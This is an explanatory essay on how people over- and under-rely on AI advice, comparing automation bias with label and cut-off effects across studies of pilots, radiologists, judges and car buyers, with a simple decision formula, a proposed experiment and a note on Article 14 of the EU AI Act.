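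Letting people ask for advice had a different effect. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, participants could look at the photographs and saw the AI's answer only if they requested it. They did so on 27% of trials and then followed it more often than people who saw it automatically. Kokje and colleagues suggest that participants asked when they were undecided. Someone who is undecided has no earlier judgement to defend. Overall accuracy didn't improve here either.

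The order of judgement and advice doesn't always matter. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, AI advice helped people detect deepfakes equally whether they saw it with the case or after evaluating the case on their own.

### Keeping human and AI judgements separate

If people defend their first answers, an organisation could avoid asking them to revise those answers. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer.

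Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure with 10 existing datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions about skin cancer, misinformation, rearrest and other subjects. They paired the answers of people who had worked without AI and compared the results with those of people who had received AI advice. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average, and at least slightly more accurate in every dataset.

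The difference came from cases where the person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, people who received its advice adopted it 34% of the time, while the second person independently chose the right answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who received its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person chose correctly 47% of the time.

The first kind of disagreement made up 21% of all cases, and the second kind made up 13%. The procedure therefore gained about 0.21 × 37, or 8 points, from the first kind and lost about 0.13 × 33, or 4 points, from the second. The balance could shift with a less accurate AI, since people who stick to their first answers do well when the advice is usually wrong.

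These results fit the idea that people become committed to their first answer, but other explanations are possible. Someone who got a case wrong may have misread the evidence, and will probably misread it again even if they feel free to change their mind, while a second person looks at it afresh. The procedure also uses more labour, because between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, needed a second person. To separate these influences, researchers could give the disputed cases to a second person who does see the AI's answer but hasn't yet given their own. If that person accepted correct advice much more often than the first, the first person's reluctance would have to come from having already answered, whether because of commitment or their earlier reading of the case.

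## Category effects and automation bias compared

People who cling to a first answer reject advice that could have corrected it. Research on automation bias has mostly dealt with the opposite mistake, in which people follow a machine despite having better information. Category effects can also cause that mistake. If a doctor orders a biopsy because a machine wrongly labels a case "suspicious", the doctor may be trusting the machine too much or reacting to the word, and the decision to biopsy is not enough to tell which.

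### False prompts in a flight simulator

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) called the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention, while they also watched gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half the students had a computer that announced these events and told them what to press. They knew that the computer could make mistakes and that the gauges and the map were always right.

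The computer failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the computer missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Skitka and colleagues call it an omission error when people fail to notice a problem because the machine doesn't announce it. On six other occasions, the computer gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Obeying such an instruction is a commission error, and students obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six (65%). Nearly a quarter of the students obeyed all six, and only one obeyed none.

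Students who used the computer still responded correctly to more of the 100 events than those without it (88.7 compared with 83.7). But they could have done even better by treating its instructions as reminders to check the gauges.

Skitka wanted to know whether students had seen the contradiction and sided with the computer, or had never looked. In a follow-up, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other failing. They learned how reliable each source was, from 50% to 90%, and chose which engine to turn off. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), they averaged 0.01. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable.

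Skitka concludes that people make commission errors because they don't check the other information, since the preference for the computer disappeared when both sources were clearly visible. The comparison is imperfect because the students in the follow-up didn't have to steer an aircraft while they decided.

In two similar experiments, people instead leaned towards whichever source called for action when the other called for doing nothing. In a story about a nuclear reactor, where positive scores favoured the computer and negative scores the gauges, the average was 0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. Some people may therefore follow a "high risk" label because it calls for action, regardless of its source.

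Professional pilots also made commission errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Wrong suggestions about medical scans

Later studies often tested doctors. Radiologists sort mammograms into standard categories, called BI-RADS, which indicate how suspicious an image looks and guide what the doctor does next. In 2023 Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists chose the correct category.

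| Radiologist's experience | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely to follow it than either of the other groups.

The gap between the columns is an inexact measure of over-reliance, because radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram and nobody knows how many they would have misread alone. Some of the 12 may have been hard cases, and correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated and that the first ten suggestions served to make it credible. A hospital's system might make fewer mistakes and earn trust more slowly.

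In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI, which provides a baseline for measuring the AI's effect. Where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3% without the AI. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the drop for inexperienced readers is too large to attribute to difficult scans, because they read the same scans without AI.

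AI can also make doctors overlook something. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, readers typically detected 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was none. Eye tracking showed they also looked less at the images in those cases. That fits Skitka's explanation, since a doctor who barely looks at a tumour has no evidence to weigh against the AI's suggestion.

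*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026) reported an experiment with 20 trainee radiologists. They read 15 written cases generated by ChatGPT, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk as a percentage and a short interpretation. For each case, trainees were randomly shown either a correct or a wrong estimate. Trainees in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a correct estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. More advanced trainees' accuracy hardly changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%.

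People sometimes accept wrong AI advice for reasons other than trust in the AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People accepted more wrong figures when correcting them took extra work. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Someone who thinks a figure is probably wrong may still accept it to save effort, which looks like automation bias in the data but doesn't require trust in the AI.

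### Rejecting advice that was right

People also override AI when they should follow it, sometimes in the same experiment where they follow it too readily. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. An AI system assessed each car from its photographs and specifications, and was right 75% of the time. The table shows every decision as a share of the total.

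| AI advice | Followed | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54.2% | 20.8% |
| Wrong | 15.3% | 9.7% |

People overrode 30.5% of the recommendations, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Their final accuracy was 63.9%, and always following the AI would have raised it by 11 percentage points. But they also accepted 61% of the wrong recommendations. A researcher who looked only at the correct recommendations would conclude that people distrusted the AI, while one who looked only at the wrong recommendations would suspect automation bias.

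Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, these participants followed correct advice 80.0% of the time, compared with 70.8% for people who saw only the overall verdict. They also overrode wrong advice less often (25.0% compared with 37.5%). Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore influenced people even though it gave no information about whether the advice was correct, much as a redundant label would. Participants didn't know how the cars had been chosen, so it was reasonable for them to use agreement as a cue.

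*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large American city who received a risk assessment with a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. To test whether overrides improved decisions, the paper compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, for example, the paper estimates how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. Using the same release rate separates a judge's skill from their leniency.

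Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so Angelova and colleagues estimated it from the records of other judges, relying on the court's more or less random assignment of cases. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than choosing defendants at random. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

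The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, which the algorithm didn't consider. The less successful judges gave too much weight to details that predicted little, such as an address in another state. For most of these judges, more overriding meant worse predictions, a pattern of under-reliance. This conclusion assumes that only misconduct should matter, as the city's law required.

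Another experiment shows that an AI can influence people who reject most of its advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 people used patients' symptoms to diagnose a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They used one AI model trained on equal numbers of each disease and another trained mostly on dengue, a flaw called class imbalance. Both models were right in half of the cases that participants saw. When participants first answered wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time with the balanced model but only 12% with the unbalanced one. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answers 58% of the time with the balanced model and 75% with the unbalanced one.

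Even so, participants chose dengue more often after seeing the unbalanced model's advice, and over the 60 cases their first answers drifted towards dengue too. Because they knew that dengue was very rare in Europe, the paper describes this drift as base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is, and says the AI made it worse. The low rate of switching is less clearly a mistake. Someone who believes that dengue is very rare has good reason to reject an AI that keeps suggesting it, even if some of those suggestions are right.

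### One formula for both effects

To compare automation bias with a category effect, it helps to write down what goes into a decision. Suppose that a person's chance of acting, for example by ordering a biopsy or refusing a loan, rises with this total:

a + b × score + g × label + k × own evidence

- The number a is the person's general readiness to act.
- The weights b and g show how strongly they respond to the AI's score and to its label.
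- The weight k shows how strongly they respond to their own evidence, which is positive if it favours acting and negative if it doesn't.

Automation bias means that *k* is too small compared with *b* and *g*. A category effect means that *g* is above zero even though the person knows the score. The drift towards dengue would appear as a rise in *a*, because participants became more inclined to choose dengue before seeing any advice on the case.

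The next table uses invented numbers. The score is measured in tens of points above or below 50, and the label is coded as +1 for "high" and −1 for "low". With a = 0, an unbiased person has weights of b = 1, g = 0 and k = 1. Automation bias lowers k to 0.2, and a category effect raises g to 1. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−total), turns each total into a chance of acting, so a total of zero means 50%.

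| Score and label | Own evidence | Unbiased | Automation bias | Category effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48, "low" | None | 45% | 45% | 23% |
| 52, "high" | None | 55% | 55% | 77% |
| 70, "high" | −4 (strongly against) | 12% | 77% | 27% |

The category effect increases the difference between the first two cases from 10 points to 54. Automation bias does not change that difference, but it makes the person act in the last case, where they should have held back because of their own evidence. The two can occur together, since a person can have both a high g and a low k.

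We can call k "too small" only if we know how good the person's evidence is. In the flight simulator, the gauges were always right, so students should have trusted them over anything the computer told them. In the loan experiment, the right k was zero, and specialists made it too large. Most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study seem to have made a similar mistake by giving weight to evidence that didn't help them predict misconduct.

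A low k in the data can also mean either that a student saw the gauges but gave them too little weight, or that the student never looked at them. Skitka's follow-up suggests that not looking is more common, at least when people are busy.

### Where the predictions differ

The formula gives four ways to tell the effects apart. The table shows the results expected from each effect alone, assuming the label has no practical consequences.

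| Test | Automation bias | Category effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare scores just above and just below the cut-off | Similar decisions if the score is visible | A jump | A jump in shopping choices; no test with AI advice among these studies |
| Attribute the same label to a person | Weaker influence | Same influence | Indirect support for automation bias; no direct test among these studies |
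| Show the score to people who had seen only the label | The jump disappears | Part of the jump remains | No test with AI advice among these studies |
| Present strong contrary evidence | People often disregard it | It outweighs the label | Support for automation bias when people have to look for the evidence |

Mistakes from a category effect should cluster near the cut-off, because the score matters more than the label when the score is far from it. With the invented weights and no other evidence, changing the label from "low" to "high" raises the chance of acting from 27% to 73% at a score of 50, but only from 95% to 99% at a score of 90. Automation bias can cause a mistake at any score if the person's own evidence contradicts the AI's recommendation.

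The trainee radiologists made many mistakes far from any cut-off. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues set every wrong estimate at least 33 percentage points from the correct one, and half of them more than 40 points away. Early-stage trainees evidently followed advice that contradicted the written findings by a wide margin, which looks more like automation bias than confusion between neighbouring scores. Wang's shopping experiments, which involved no advice from a machine, and the jumps among Kentucky's judges, who heard only the label, do not settle the question.

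Whether the source of a label matters is harder to judge. Automation bias is by definition about machines, so the same wrong label should have less influence if people think a colleague assigned it. A category effect should be just as strong whoever assigned the label. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether 80 faces were real or AI-generated, with guidance that supposedly came from either AI or people. The guidance was right half the time. Among those who received AI guidance, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. Trust in other people made no difference among those who received human guidance.

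This suggests that attitudes to machines play a part, as they did in Beck and colleagues' experiment. It doesn't show that people followed AI guidance more than human guidance overall, and people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways. Category effects also occur without a machine, as the experiments with lines and cupcakes showed. A direct test would give people the same score and label, attributed to two different sources.

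A jump is reasonable while the score is hidden, so the useful comparison is how people respond when the score is shown again. Someone with no category effect (g = 0) should stop reacting to the label, while someone with a category effect should still treat 48 and 52 as further apart than they are. The loan experiment never showed a score and a verdict together. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues showed trainees a percentage beside an interpretation, but both were right in one version of a case and wrong in the other, so either could have caused the trainees' mistakes.

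Strong enough contrary evidence should outweigh a label, because a category effect adds only a fixed amount of weight. In the simulator, the gauges were the strongest evidence possible, yet students followed two-thirds of the false instructions. This is the clearest sign of automation bias in any of these experiments. But when Skitka showed people the contrary evidence directly, along with its reliability, they no longer preferred the computer. Automation bias therefore seems to persist despite strong evidence mainly when people have to look for that evidence themselves.

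Automation bias also differs from category effects because it includes omission errors, such as when a student misses a red gauge because the computer gave no alert. Nobody has put the case in a category, so a category account could explain the error only if people treat the absence of an alert as a label, such as "normal". This is plausible for a simple alarm with two levels.

### When the label is also the recommendation

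Many labels used in practice include a recommended action as well as a level of risk. A BI-RADS category implies a next step, so a radiologist who follows a wrong category may be deferring to the AI, thinking in categories, or doing what the category normally requires. In Angelova and colleagues' study, judges became much less likely to release defendants at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain. They may have been responding to the category, to the machine's advice, or to the blame they might face for ignoring that advice.

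If people see a label but no score, the formula shrinks to a + g × label + k × own evidence. Consider two doctors who both see "high". One has g = 1 and k = 0.2, and the other has g = 5 and k = 1. With a at zero, both are more likely than not to act until their own evidence against acting is stronger than −5:

- First doctor: 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = 0
- Second doctor: 5 + 1 × (−5) = 0

The first doctor gives too little weight to their own evidence, and the second gives too much weight to the label, but they start to override at the same point. They differ in how consistently they decide. If the evidence is −3, the first doctor acts 60% of the time and the second 88%. A researcher couldn't distinguish them from an ordinary count of accepted and overridden recommendations, and would have to know how strong each doctor's evidence was and watch them decide many similar cases.

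This makes it hard to classify the mammography result. The radiologists followed wrong suggestions, and "automation bias" is a fair description of that. But the experiment doesn't show whether they would have followed a wrong percentage as readily as a wrong category, or a wrong category from a colleague as readily as one from a computer.

### An experiment that could separate them

A researcher could estimate all the weights in one experiment, for example with loan officers who decide whether to refuse an application. The officers would see the AI's exact estimate of the risk of default and type it in before deciding, so nobody could overlook it. Some applications would also carry a "high" or "low" label. A visible random draw would put the cut-off at either 45 or 55, so an estimate of 50 would be "high" for some officers and "low" for others. The officers would know the label added no information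 and had no consequences.

The researcher would also give the officers a separate document, such as a letter from an employer, that counted for or against the applicant. Past records would show how much weight such a letter deserves. In half the cases the letter would be on the main screen, and in the rest the officer would have to click to open it. Half the officers would believe that the score and label came from an AI, and the other half would believe that they came from a human analyst with the same track record.

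With the invented weights from the table, the two effects would produce different results:

- For a score of 50 and no letter, a category effect would raise the refusal rate from 27% with "low" to 73% with "high". Automation bias would leave it at 50% with either label.
- For a score of 50 and no label, replacing a letter that counts against the applicant (+2) with one that counts in their favour (−2) would lower an unbiased officer's refusal rate from 88% to 12%. With automation bias it would fall only from 60% to 40%.

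If officers neglected the letter only when they had to click to see it, the cause would be that they didn't look. If they also neglected it on the main screen, they would be discounting evidence they could easily see. If they responded more to the AI than to the analyst, that would show that it mattered whether the source was a machine.

Real effects may be much smaller than these. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference around 50%, the researcher would need about 390 independent decisions in each of the two groups, and more in practice because one person's decisions resemble each other. Another group could see "high: refuse" instead of "high", to measure what a recommendation adds to a label. The officers shouldn't have to say whether they agree with the AI before they decide, since Humr and Canan's delegation experiment did not establish whether being asked this changes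 the decision.

### Automation bias in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to stay aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system, and to disregard or override its output. The article doesn't mention the effects of labels or cut-offs.

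These obligations don't apply yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the part of the Act that contains Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. For high-risk AI embedded in products, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the date as 2 August 2028.

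Some evidence suggests that making people aware of automation bias helps. In another of Skitka's simulator experiments, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Those who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand obeyed an average of 2.59 of six false instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Telling students that they must verify every instruction, adding a second crew member, and displaying the word "Verify" on the screen made no significant difference.

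In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to classify fictional tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Participants followed fewer of its wrong suggestions if they had read that it was wrong 20% of the time than if they had read the equivalent statement that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about AI errors also made participants less likely to pick up the AI's bias, but those who had read the warning still made more mistakes than people who classified the samples without the AI.

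Warnings like these encourage people to rely more on their own evidence. That would have helped the students in the simulator, but it could harm the car buyers, who already rejected 28% of correct advice, or judges whose overrides are no better than chance. A warning about over-reliance also would not help a loan officer see that applicants with scores of 49 and 51 are almost equally risky when one is labeled "low" and the other "high".
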